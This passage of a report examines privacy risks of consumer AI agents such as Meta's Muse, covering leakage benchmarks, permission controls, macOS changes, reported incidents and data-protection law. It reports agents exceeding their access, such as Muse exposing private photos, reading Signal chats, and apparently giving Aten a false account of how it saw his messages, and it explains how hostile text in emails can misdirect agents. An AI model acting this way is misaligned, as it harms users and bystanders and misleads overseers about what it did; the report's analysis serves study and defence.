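| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

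All six agents completed nearly all their tasks, but their leakage rates differed by up to 62 percentage points. Anthropic's larger model, Opus, leaked less than its smaller one, Sonnet. The agent that completed the most tasks in the table also leaked the most. The surrounding software also affected leakage, since Opus 5 leaked on 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw.

Goel and Gurevych found a similar spread among earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7 shared what it should in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked in 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro shared what it should in 96.6% and leaked in 98.3%. Across all 15 agents, the more useful ones tended to leak slightly more, but the correlation was weak (0.49) and could have been due to chance. *CI-Work*, a benchmark of office tasks, also found that higher usefulness often came with more violations. One likely reason is message length, because an agent that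 includes all the information it has will share both the necessary facts and the private ones.

A model's ranking can also change from one benchmark to another. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst leakage rate of the 12 agents that Guo and colleagues tested, but the best of the six unmodified models that Staab and colleagues tested. The two benchmarks used different tasks, and Gemini models helped write and score the second, which may have favoured Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that advertises a good score on one benchmark has not shown that its agent is discreet in general.

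The models protected some kinds of information much better than others. In the study by Guo and colleagues, agents leaked on average 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, compared with 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Models seem to recognise information that looks sensitive in any setting, but they do worse with facts that are sensitive only when certain people see them, such as a hotel booking that shows when a home will be empty.

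### How much usefulness does privacy cost?

Staab and colleagues designed every errand so that an agent could complete it without leaking, and many of the leaks in these experiments did not help the user. For these errands, users would not have to choose between a useful agent and a discreet one.

Telling models to protect privacy has had mixed results. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to share only what was necessary, it shared fewer inappropriate facts but also fewer necessary ones. Staab and colleagues added a general instruction to preserve privacy, which changed the share of errands without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points and made one model worse.

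Goel and Gurevych got better results with more specific instructions, which had agents name the recipient and the norms for that person before writing anything. Averaged over three models, leakage on the scenarios the agents attempted fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, while usefulness rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Naming the recipient and norms first probably helped the agents choose what to include as well as what to leave out.

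Staab and colleagues tested a more elaborate method, also called PrivacyFlow, in which the agent plans each disclosure and considers what the recipient could infer from it. The method cut the number of errands in which the agent leaked data by 53–80%. Usefulness fell from 0.970 to 0.942 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but from 0.902 to 0.716 for DeepSeek V3.2. In the detailed comparison for Gemini, the method fixed 382 leaks, and only 26 of those fixes made the agent fail at an errand it had previously completed. Most of the lost usefulness came from clumsy plans on errands in which the agent had never leaked data.

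That suggests better engineering could recover much of the loss, although the method took 3.9 times as long for Gemini. An agent can also ask its user when it is unsure. With questions allowed, GPT-5.4 got through 98.2% of sequences without an unauthorised leak while remaining reasonably useful, but it asked on 89.4% of errands. The simulated user accepted most of its proposals, but a real person who grew irritated by the questions might not.

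### Can good performance raise the risk?

Doing a job well may also make privacy worse, in three ways. The evidence for them varies.

**More data improves results, so users supply more.** This has reasonable experimental support. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, tested systems that give agents a memory and found that limiting what an agent could recall reduced inappropriate disclosure but also made the agent less helpful. They argue that an agent is badly placed to protect information while trying to use it. However, extra data helps only if it is relevant. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added facts that a task did not need, GPT-5 leaked more and became no more useful. Connecting one more account could therefore improve some tasks while adding risk to all the others.

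**Users may give an agent wider permissions after it does well.** A user who has approved 30 good emails, for instance, may stop checking them. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Robb, for example, showed the reverse effect when he reduced Muse's access after it failed. If the effect is common, an agent could do more harm in total as it improves, because people would use it more. An agent that leaks data on 2% of errands and runs 50 a month will leak once a month on average. If its rate falls to 1% but its user gives it 200 errands a month, it will leak twice a month. A company could test for this effect by comparing what users let an agent do before and after a run of successful errands.

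**More capable models infer more.** In experiments, language models have identified people from anonymised interviews and posts, which is strong evidence that they can infer personal information. In a smaller example from Mireshghallah and Li, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a hidden comment on a web page. Pet names are common answers to password recovery questions. Recipients can use capable models too, so a vague message may reveal more than its sender intended. Staab and colleagues describe an agent that mentioned "medical hardship" to a hospital's debt collectors, who could look up the patient's records. There is less evidence that consumer agents already harm their users this way. Agents can also use this ability to protect people, by predicting what a recipient will infer and leaving out the clue.

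### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of agents can reply that users chose this trade and gain from it, which is often right when the data is the user's own. Tan knew which accounts Muse could read and avoided waiting on hold with an insurer. Someone with a chronic illness might happily accept a few indiscreet emails in return for never chasing another referral. An outsider's own preference for privacy isn't enough reason to call that choice a mistake.

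The reply is weaker when the user didn't understand the trade. Robb granted the permission that exposed his address, and Phia's users accepted Chrome's notice, but that doesn't show they wanted what followed. The reply doesn't apply to the volunteer whose addiction history reached the food bank, who made no such choice.

Differences in how much people value privacy don't account for the benchmark results. Mireshghallah et al. and Guo et al. had a language model judge each disclosure from three points of view: someone who guards their privacy closely, someone who weighs costs and benefits, and someone who is mostly unconcerned. They counted a disclosure as a leak only if all three objected. Real people might disagree with these simulated ones, but the method excludes most disclosures that only an unusually private person would object to.

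An agent adds much less exposure when its provider already has the data. Google stores its users' Gmail, so letting a Google agent search it doesn't give the messages to a new company, though the agent may still combine or reuse them in new ways. The exposure is greater when the agent comes from a different company or sends the information to someone outside. For example, Meta already had Robb's address because he had entered it on Marketplace, but Muse then sent it to Usman.

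The most promising reply is that models will learn what to withhold. Opus 4.7 was both useful and fairly careful, which shows that a model doesn't have to leak to be helpful. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method that reduced a small model's leaks on the CIMemories tasks. After 48 tasks, the original model had leaked about 26% of the facts it should have withheld, and the trained model had leaked less than 5%.

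Models won't necessarily get better at protecting privacy, because companies also train them to be helpful. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that this training can make a model share private information from its memory without being asked, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that even when a model refuses to reveal a digit or a yes-or-no fact, an attacker who has studied the model can infer it from the model's other wording.

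Leaks to the wrong recipient will probably become rarer if companies measure them and train models against them. But training a model to disclose less doesn't limit what the company does with its own copies of the data. Ordinary code uploaded the web pages to Phia, so a more careful model wouldn't have prevented it.

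## Can permissions and technical safeguards keep access within bounds?

Training a model to be discreet makes leaks less likely, but a permission can make some leaks impossible. An agent that can't reach its user's bank account can't disclose the balance, however badly it judges a situation. This works only if something other than the model enforces the limit. An instruction like "Don't open emails from my doctor" is only text, which the model may misunderstand or overlook. A filter in the agent's software is stronger, though the company that wrote it can change it or make a mistake. An email service or operating system can enforce the strongest limits, because it can refuse a request whatever the agent does.

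Three kinds of control apply to most tasks a user gives an agent. A connector's scope sets what the agent may do in another service. The user's phone or computer controls what each program can access. The agent may also ask the user to approve an action, either once or for all future requests. All of these controls can allow much more than a task needs.

| Errand | What it needs | What the user may have to allow |
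|---|---|---|
| Find the due date of an electricity bill | One email | Reading the whole mailbox |
| Summarise one group chat on a Mac | One conversation | Full Disk Access, which also covers email and other private files |
| Arrange for a buyer to collect a keyboard | Giving one buyer an address | Sharing the address with any buyer, unless the user approves each message |

### What a connector's scope leaves open

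When a user connects a mailbox, the email service gives the agent a token with a scope. Email scopes mostly separate actions, such as reading and sending, and Muse's choice between the two follows the same division. They don't separate senders, so a user who wants help with electricity bills can't use the scope to share the electricity company's emails without also sharing their doctor's.

The agent's company could add a filter that gives the model only the electricity company's emails. That would protect the doctor's letter from a mistake by the model. But the token would still work for the whole mailbox, so the user would have to trust the company's filter, and anyone who stole the token could bypass it. A user who wants a firmer limit could open a second email account, have bills sent there, and connect only that one.

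Permissions also tend to last longer than the task they were granted for. A token can keep giving an agent access to new messages for months, until the user revokes it. Revoking it stops further requests but doesn't delete the copies the agent has already made, as Instinct's users learned.

Permissions are hard to set partly because nobody knows in advance what data an agent will need. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, point out that permissions granted at installation suit programs with fixed functions. A torch app never needs the user's contacts, but an agent works out its steps as it goes, so a new task may need different data. Developers therefore often give agents unrestricted access, which goes against the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. The outside tools an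 agent uses can make this worse. A badly written travel tool, for example, might have the agent supply a passport number for a domestic flight.

### The Mac's controls

An agent installed on a computer can reach data without a connector. Muse came to the Mac in September 2026. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026), it works with the user's files, messages, calendar, notes and mail inside the apps that hold them.

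Like ChatGPT's Messages plugin, Muse needs Full Disk Access to read the Messages archive. IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the steps as Meta's David Singleton described them. The user grants Muse Full Disk Access, confirms this in the Mac's settings, waits for the app to restart, and then chooses how much access Muse has to Messages. The options, which include none and read-only, are greyed out until Full Disk Access is on.

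These steps make it hard to agree by accident. But the choice between no access and read-only is a setting in Muse. By the time the user makes it, macOS has already given the app access to the rest of the protected files, so the user is relying on Meta's software not to read them.

### The messages on Jason Aten's Mac

In September, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., was messaging his podcast co-host about the new iPhones. Moments later, Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. It also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten says he never gave Muse permission to read his messages and remembers "explicitly choosing not to", according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*.

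When Aten asked Muse how it knew, it replied, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history." The Verge, as quoted by Tsai, reported that Muse had no good answer when Aten asked how it was receiving the previews.

Meta disputes that Muse read the messages without permission. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, called the feature "entirely opt-in" and said Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and Muse's Messages connector. Singleton added that a bug in Muse could not bypass the Mac's protections. Aten told Grantham-Philips that he had granted neither permission, and he had written in his original article that Full Disk Access was off when Muse read the messages.

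In *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026), independent developer Manton Reece describes testing part of Meta's claim. He added code to his own Mac app to try to open the Messages database without Full Disk Access, and macOS blocked it. When the app tried to go through another program that did have access, macOS displayed a request for approval that Aten would have noticed. Reece is fairly confident that Muse doesn't read the database without permission, and he thinks Muse made up its explanation about notifications.

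Reece's tests support Meta's account of the database, but they don't explain how information about the conversation reached Muse. Aten may have granted access and forgotten, or Muse may have obtained the text another way. For example, an app with permission to view the screen could in principle read a message as it pops up, though no public evidence shows that Muse did this. The Mac's record of permission changes and Muse's activity log for that day would be much better evidence than anyone's memory or Muse's explanation.

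Meta could make such disputes rarer by having Muse label each suggestion with its source, such as "from Messages, 10.42 am". The software that fetched the data, rather than the model, would have to supply the label. A user who had refused access to Messages but saw it on a label would know something was wrong and have a record to show Meta.

### What Apple has changed

On 2 October, Apple announced new controls for the Mac. It warned that some developers were gaining access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding, and that the risks would "grow substantially" as agents became more capable. Bloomberg's *Apple to Tighten Mac Data Controls in Guard Against AI Agents* (2026) reported that apps would get Full Disk Access only "with very explicit user action". Apple didn't name Muse or any other agent, so only the timing links the announcement to Aten's complaint.

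The new controls first appeared on 16 November, in the second test version of macOS 27.3. Apple has split one very broad switch in two. In macOS 27.2, that switch lets an app send email, edit photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app, according to a report quoted in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). One of the new switches is for assistive technology, such as software for people who can't use a mouse. The other is for programs that automate tasks. It lets users choose which apps a program can control, so a user could let an agent control Mail but not Messages.

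Mac users can require a program to ask each time it needs access, and a menu bar indicator now shows when one app is controlling another (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*). Some early testers were annoyed that they couldn't dismiss the indicator, especially for programs they had approved long ago, such as window managers. People who learn to ignore the indicator for these programs may also ignore it when an AI agent is controlling an app.

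Full Disk Access has also become harder to grant, as *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes. The Mac now suggests choosing specific folders instead. Users who still want to grant everything have to click a red button for each type of data at risk, then enter their password. The settings describe full access as meant for apps that copy or scan everything, such as backup and security software, which doesn't seem to include an agent that books restaurants.

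One of the two main criticisms from Tsai, who develops Mac apps, was that an app couldn't specify which folders it needed, so users had to work this out from the developer's instructions. Apple advised anyone unsure to contact the developer, who may well prefer broader access. The next test version seems to address this. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) describes a feature called Private Folders, which lets an app request specific sensitive folders rather than the whole disk. The request also shows how many emails or messages the app could read, according to *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* (Levytam, 2026). A figure like "41,000 emails" could make it much clearer how much data users would be sharing than the word "Mail" does.

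Tsai's other criticism was that users couldn't grant read-only access. Read-only access would stop an agent from deleting or changing files, but it would do less for privacy. Tsai worries less about apps reading his files because he blocks most apps on his Mac from using the internet. Users can't block Muse this way because it runs in Meta's cloud.

Private Folders narrows an agent's access, but most tasks still need less than it shares. A user who shares the Messages folder so that an agent can summarise one group chat would presumably share every other conversation in it. The new controls also apply only to new requests. If someone gave Muse Full Disk Access in September, Muse will keep it after the update unless they change the setting. macOS 27.3 was still in testing in early December, so most Mac users didn't have these controls yet.

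### Do people notice what they are approving?

Asking for approval at the moment of action can be the most precise of the three controls. "Send your home address to Usman?" names the information and the recipient, so the user can judge both. Robb's "always allow" permission, by contrast, covered buyers who hadn't yet written to him. But an errand may involve a dozen such questions, and users may stop reading them or grant a standing permission to avoid them.

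Wu and colleagues tested how well people make these decisions. They asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. For some requests, participants picked the data they thought the assistant would need. They then made 20 sets of permission decisions, choosing between "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never share" for each piece of data. The requests covered eight areas of life, from entertainment to finance. In five of the 20 sets, the researchers added data that the task didn't need.

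About 90% of participants approved sharing data the task didn't need in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw, and only 3% never did. Nobody made the right choice every time. Withholding data that a task needed was also common, but much less so.

What participants believed about a task made a large difference.

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | How often they shared it |
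|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

Wu and colleagues take the 78% as a sign that many users believe an agent even when it is wrong. That may be part of the explanation, but in the cases this row covers, participants had also judged the data necessary, so they may have misunderstood what the task required. The last row is more worrying for anyone who relies on user approval as a safeguard, because participants who recognised that the data was unnecessary still shared it more than a third of the time.

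Participants were more careful with data that looks sensitive. They withheld social security numbers 46.3% of the time and passport details 54.0% of the time, even though tasks often needed this information. By contrast, they overshared the name of a work chat space in 88.9% of cases, probably because they weren't sure whether the task required it. The language models in the leakage benchmarks had a similar weakness.

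Ordinary users may do worse than the study's participants, because the researchers asked participants about privacy beforehand to make them more alert and warned them with every decision that the agent might request unnecessary data. On the other hand, none of the data was real, so participants had little to lose by sharing it.

The study also tested an easier task than many approvals involve, because participants saw each type of data listed by name. A person approving a draft email has to notice for themselves that its third sentence mentions their father's chemotherapy, and there is much less evidence on how often people do. Researchers could test this by asking people to approve a series of drafts, a few of which contain a private detail the recipient doesn't need. They could then compare how many of these details people catch after three harmless drafts and after 30.

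### Predicting what a user would allow

Wu and colleagues propose that software should make most permission decisions. Their permission assistant uses a language model to find patterns in a user's past choices. It also uses collaborative filtering to learn from people who chose similarly, much as a film service recommends what similar viewers liked. The assistant would run separately from the agent's own model, so that a mistaken or misled agent couldn't grant itself permission.

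The assistant predicted participants' decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Without any history for a user, its accuracy was 66.9%, which improved by 10.8% when it had the user's decisions from one to four earlier requests. When it made only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left a substantial share of decisions to the user.

These are good results for such a small amount of data, but an error becomes more likely when an errand needs several decisions. If an errand needs six and the assistant's mistakes are independent, it would get all six right on about 38% of errands at 85.1% accuracy, and on about 71% at 94.4%. Many mistakes would be harmless, such as withholding a favourite film genre. Some would release information the user wanted to keep private, and the user might never know, since the assistant's purpose is to avoid asking.

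The assistant would probably predict choices least accurately in shopping, finance and travel, where mistakes matter most. Only 32–44% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything in those areas, compared with around 85% in entertainment and smart home tasks. That consistency makes the next choice easy to predict. Wu and colleagues also looked at the ten participants whose choices varied most within an area. All ten rated privacy as very important, and they often refused to share a bank account number but allowed a savings goal. People who think most carefully about privacy may therefore benefit least from automation.

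Accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, and people overshared. An assistant that perfectly predicted a careless user's choices would still approve sharing data that the task didn't need. It would be safer to also check separately whether the task requires the data. The assistant could then share low-risk data automatically when both the prediction and the check support sharing it, and ask the user before sharing anything financial, medical or about someone else.

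### Muse's safeguards and what happened in testing

Meta says it has built protection into Muse so that users don't have to catch every mistake. Giving each user a separate virtual machine should stop one user's agent from reading another's files, and it limits the damage if somebody breaks into one machine. The separation doesn't restrict what the agent does with its own user's data, and Meta acknowledges that it doesn't keep the company out of standard machines.

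Meta also describes a checking process called Sentinel. In general, a checker can compare an agent's next action with the user's request, then block the action or ask the user about it. This helps most if the checker makes different mistakes from the agent.

A checker's protection depends on how much it misses. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a month, four of which would disclose something private, and the checker catches 90% of those four. The user would have a leak about once every two and a half months rather than once a week. If the checker also wrongly stopped 2% of the harmless actions, it would interrupt the user about four times a month, which most people would probably accept. But a checker that follows the user's permissions can't correct a permission that is too broad. Robb's standing permission covered his address, so such a checker might well have let Muse send it.

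Meta promised to add encryption later in 2026, but in early December it was unclear whether it had. The effect would depend on who holds the key. If Meta holds it, encryption protects mainly against someone who steals the stored data. If only the user's devices hold it, Meta's staff couldn't read the stored files either. Either way, a language model normally has to process unencrypted text, so data would still be exposed on the computer that runs the model unless Meta protected that too.

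Meta's public statements about Muse were more reassuring than its employees' accounts. Meta launched the agent despite internal concerns about how it handled sensitive data, Reuters reported in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* (Paul, 2026). Staff posts from as late as launch week described Muse uploading sensitive information without permission. In another case, when someone asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it bypassed its restrictions and exposed the person's private iCloud photos.

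The same posts also contained praise for Muse. One employee found it so useful for itineraries and transport that they called it "the third participant" on their honeymoon. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that Meta had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and that it now met the company's minimum requirements for safety and privacy. He also said it was impossible to promise there would never be a mistake.

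Employees test products to find such problems, and readers can't tell from posts like these how often the problems happened or which ones Meta fixed before launch. But more reports followed after the public had started using Muse. In November, *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) covered a second Reuters report on staff posts, which described Muse reading chats from the encrypted messaging app Signal and posting bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents. With millions of users, an error could be rare for any one person and still affect many people every week. Meta could publish the number of confirmed incidents per million errands so that outsiders can judge whether "isolated" is accurate.

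### When an agent reads hostile text

Agents can make mistakes on their own, but other people can also cause them. An agent reads emails and web pages that strangers wrote, and its model receives this text in much the same form as the user's request. The model can't always distinguish the user's instructions from a stranger's, so hostile text can misdirect the agent.

*Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on using agents for correspondence, explains why giving an agent access to a mailbox is especially risky. It uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive information and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with full access to an email account has all three. Because password resets also arrive by email, someone who misdirected the agent could get into accounts that the user never connected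 to it.

Narrower access limits the harm a misled agent can do, though it doesn't make the agent harder to mislead. If hostile text misdirects an agent that can read only a folder of electricity bills, the attacker might learn the user's address and how much power they use. If the agent is connected to a whole mailbox, a bank and a photo library, the same failure could expose most of the user's private life, along with that of their friends.

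The agent's account also becomes more valuable to thieves as the user connects more to it, because someone who gets into the account may get everything the agent can reach. A stolen shopping password might expose only one order history. In September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle reported a flaw in Muse for Mac that could let malicious software already on the computer capture the user's voice prompts and obtain a token for their Muse account.

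When *Agentic Email* was published in February, its author had not heard of any major breach caused by an email agent, but warned that attackers might not have started trying seriously. The essay describes one person's more cautious setup, in which the agent can read email but can't send it or connect to the internet. The agent writes draft replies and proposed actions in a plain text file for the person to review. A malicious email could still distort a draft, but the agent would have no direct way to send out private information.

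This arrangement gives up much of what people want from an agent. In the flight example, the agent could find the booking, check the calendar and draft a message to the client, but the traveller would still have to change the flight on the airline's website. A less strict version would let the agent contact the airline but require it to ask the traveller before sending anything to anyone else. That would make this one errand almost as convenient as before, and the traveller would get so few questions that they might read them.

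## What does the law require of these agents?

An agent might ask for a photograph of a passport's data page to set a reminder that needs only the expiry date. Where the user lives largely determines whether the company may ask for the photograph, keep it and train a model on it. European law requires a company to justify each use of personal data in advance, while US federal law mostly applies after a company has misled or harmed people.

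### The passport photograph in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any company that offers services to people in the EU, and the UK has a very similar law. Most of the duties fall on the "controller", which Article 4(7) defines as whoever decides why and how personal data is used. Meta designed Muse and decides where the photograph goes, so it would probably be the controller.

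The GDPR's purpose limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(b), requires a company to collect data for a specified, explicit purpose and not reuse it in ways incompatible with that purpose. Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), limits the data to what the purpose requires. If an agent only needs to remind a user that a document is about to expire, the expiry date is enough, and a request for the whole page is hard to defend. Both principles apply even when the user has consented.

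The company could describe the purpose more broadly, for example as "help with travel", so that the passport number would seem relevant. But European regulators' 2013 opinion on purpose limitation gives "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. A personal agent is a harder case than a website because its users want general help. It seems most sensible to treat each errand as a separate purpose, so that the agent asks for the number when the user books a flight. Whether "general help" can itself count as a purpose remains an open question.

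Asking for a photograph is sometimes reasonable, because someone with poor eyesight may find it much easier to take a picture than to type a date. The agent could read the date from the picture and then delete the image. This would be in line with Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR, which allows a company to keep identifiable data only for as long as the purpose requires.

Article 25 requires companies to build these principles into their products. Article 25(2), on data protection by default, requires a product's default settings to limit what data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can see it. An agent that follows this rule would ask for the date first and offer the camera as an option. The company is responsible even when the model generates the request on its own. Richard Nevinson of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in October that agents'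 autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). A company that breaks the Article 5 principles can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Act adds little in this case. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as safety components of regulated products or tools for use in education or the courts (Gardhouse et al.). A passport reminder doesn't fit either of these categories. EU lawmakers have also delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 and August 2028.

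### Can the company train on the photograph?

Under Article 6, a company needs a legal basis for each purpose, so its basis for the reminder doesn't cover training. Three of the six bases could plausibly apply.

| Legal basis | What it requires | Does it fit training on by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, Article 6(1)(a) | A free, informed and active choice | No. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not consent |
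| Contract, Article 6(1)(b) | A use that the service can't do without | Probably not, since the reminder works without training |
| Legitimate interests, Article 6(1)(f) | A genuine interest, a need for the data, and no stronger interest on the person's side | Possibly, with safeguards and an easy way to object |

Companies that train by default therefore have to rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in its Opinion 28/2024 that this basis can support developing AI models. It told regulators to consider what people reasonably expect and what the company does to protect them. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

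A developer has a much weaker case for training a model on a photograph of a passport than on a public post. Few people who send the picture to get a reminder would expect it to be used for training, and a developer can teach a model to read passports using invented ones. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's data collection, the Court of Justice also doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests when a company uses their data on that scale. Meta's promise to keep private messages out of training may not cover a photograph uploaded directly to Muse. Meta could remove the doubt by excluding identity documents too.

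Lawyers could disagree about whether Article 25(2) forbids training by default. Meta could argue that training is a separate, lawful purpose and that it uses only the data necessary for it. Critics could answer that this would make the rule meaningless, since a company could turn on any optional use by calling it a separate purpose. The critics' reading fits the article's aim better, but regulators have accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for training, which implies that some training can begin without users actively choosing it.

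Users can object to training under Article 21 and ask for deletion under Article 17. These rights work best before training starts. Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO accepts that removing someone's details from a trained model is an unsolved problem. Under the Board's opinion, regulators can order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully, but this would affect everyone who uses the model.

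### The friend in the inbox

A user might also ask the agent to track a partner's passport, or connect an inbox full of friends' emails. Article 2(2)(c) exempts "purely personal or household activity" from the GDPR, so most users have no duty to warn their friends. But in *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. A user whose agent published friends' messages online would probably lose the exemption too.

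The exemption protects the user but not the provider. Recital 18, part of the GDPR's official explanation of its rules, confirms that the law still applies to companies that provide the means for personal activities. The provider therefore needs its own legal basis for using a friend's data. It has no contract with the friend, and the user can't normally consent on another adult's behalf. Legitimate interests could cover a search for an electricity bill that happens to turn up a friend's email, since people expect recipients to search their mail. They are a much weaker basis for the page about a friend that Muse updates hourly.

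Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't an exception. An agent that reads an email about its user's father's chemotherapy might therefore need the father's explicit consent. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects a mixed set of data in bulk and can't separate it, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. Almost any inbox would meet that description. Applied literally, this rule could also cover ordinary webmail, so regulators will probably look for a narrower reading.

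A provider could argue that it is only a "processor", a company that handles data on someone else's instructions. This argument is strongest when the agent runs one search at the user's request and keeps nothing. OpenAI's Messages plugin comes fairly close to this case when the user keeps conversations on the computer. The argument is weaker for Muse's pages, because Muse writes them on Meta's instructions, not the user's. Any provider that trains on messages for its own benefit is a controller for that use.

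If Meta is the controller, Article 14 requires it to inform the friend, normally within a month, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Meta would no doubt rely on that exception, since writing to everyone who appears in 10 million inboxes would itself be intrusive. The friend can still ask what data Meta holds about her and request its deletion. In practice, she would have to know that someone she writes to uses Muse and show that "Priya from work" refers to her. Meta might also withhold notes that reveal private things about the user. A simpler remedy would be a public form where people could enter their email address and ask Meta to stop its agents from writing pages about them.

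Australian law draws a similar line, based more on purpose than on consent. James Patto, a Melbourne lawyer, told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that privacy law there requires explicit consent only in fairly narrow situations. Patto compares an email assistant to a spam filter, which also reads messages without asking their senders, but thinks consent matters much more once a company uses the messages for another purpose, such as training. Dana McKay of RMIT University, however, thinks senders "should have to consent" before a recipient's AI even reads their email. Patto's comparison works well for sorting and summarising, but less well for an agent that remembers what each sender said, which a spam filter has no reason to do.

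### The United States

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the practice's benefits don't outweigh that injury.

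Asking for the passport photograph would not usually break either rule. The request could be deceptive if the agent falsely said that it needed the picture to set a reminder. If the agent simply asked, the user could easily refuse and so avoid any injury. A bystander has a better unfairness argument because she can't avoid an agent she doesn't know about, but her injury would still have to be substantial.

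For many Americans, the strongest federal protection is whatever the company has promised. If Meta broke its promise to keep Muse conversations away from its advertising systems, for example, the FTC could treat that as deception. But a company can limit this protection by promising less.

The FTC has applied these rules to photographs before. In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage app that had switched on face recognition by default for most users and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, despite telling users otherwise. The company had to delete the photographs and the models it had built with them. Meta's $5 billion privacy settlement with the FTC in 2019 requires it to review the privacy risks of every new product before release. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) criticise Meta's later decision to use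 AI for risk assessments, because they consider AI unsuited to the task.

State laws go further. The California Consumer Privacy Act (Civil Code section 1798.100) requires that a company's collection, use and retention of data be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its purpose. The passport request would raise much the same problem under this rule as in Europe. The Act also treats passport numbers as sensitive, along with the contents of emails and texts that weren't meant for the company. Users can limit some uses of such data and sue if certain unencrypted records, including names with passport numbers, are stolen because of poor security. But the Act generally lets companies train on personal data without opt-in consent, and it covers only businesses above certain thresholds.

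California's law gives bystanders less protection. Its right to deletion covers data that a company collected "from the consumer", so it doesn't cover a friend's data collected from a user's inbox. The friend can still ask what the company holds about her. Since 2025, the law has also specified that an AI system capable of outputting personal information can contain that information, which may help people who want their details removed from a model.

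Maryland has the strictest rule of these. Its Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, limits the collection and use of sensitive data to what is "strictly necessary" for a specific product or service that the person has requested. The limit applies even if the person consents to more. Sensitive data includes information that reveals citizenship, so the rule covers a photograph of a passport page. If the agent needs only a date from that page, the user could type it, which makes collecting the photograph very hard to justify. Training a model on the photograph looks even harder to justify.

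The wording could also greatly limit how agents use data about bystanders. The person who requested the service must be the one the data is about, and a friend whose diagnosis appears in a user's inbox has requested nothing. Read literally, the law would stop an agent from using the diagnosis at all, even to help the user choose a kind reply. A court might well avoid that result by reading the law more narrowly.

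### What regulators have done so far

The UK has been the most active on consumer agents. In January 2026, the ICO published *Tech Futures: Agentic AI*, which warned that companies might define their purposes for using personal data too broadly so that agents can do open-ended tasks. In October, the ICO announced that ten developers, including Meta, OpenAI and Google, had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. It also asked for evidence on agents by 20 November. A week before that deadline, it released *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on how existing law applies to AI in advertising, including agents that act for consumers.

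Muse launched in the UK on 24 November. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the ICO said it had told Meta beforehand that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data, which suggests that the regulator is also thinking about bystanders. Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which should let the ICO see problems early. The statement doesn't explain what Meta will report, and it neither approves nor faults Muse. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the UK's competition and financial regulators also issued statements that day. They pointed out that consumer law applies to agents and that an agent handling people's finances may need to follow financial rules.

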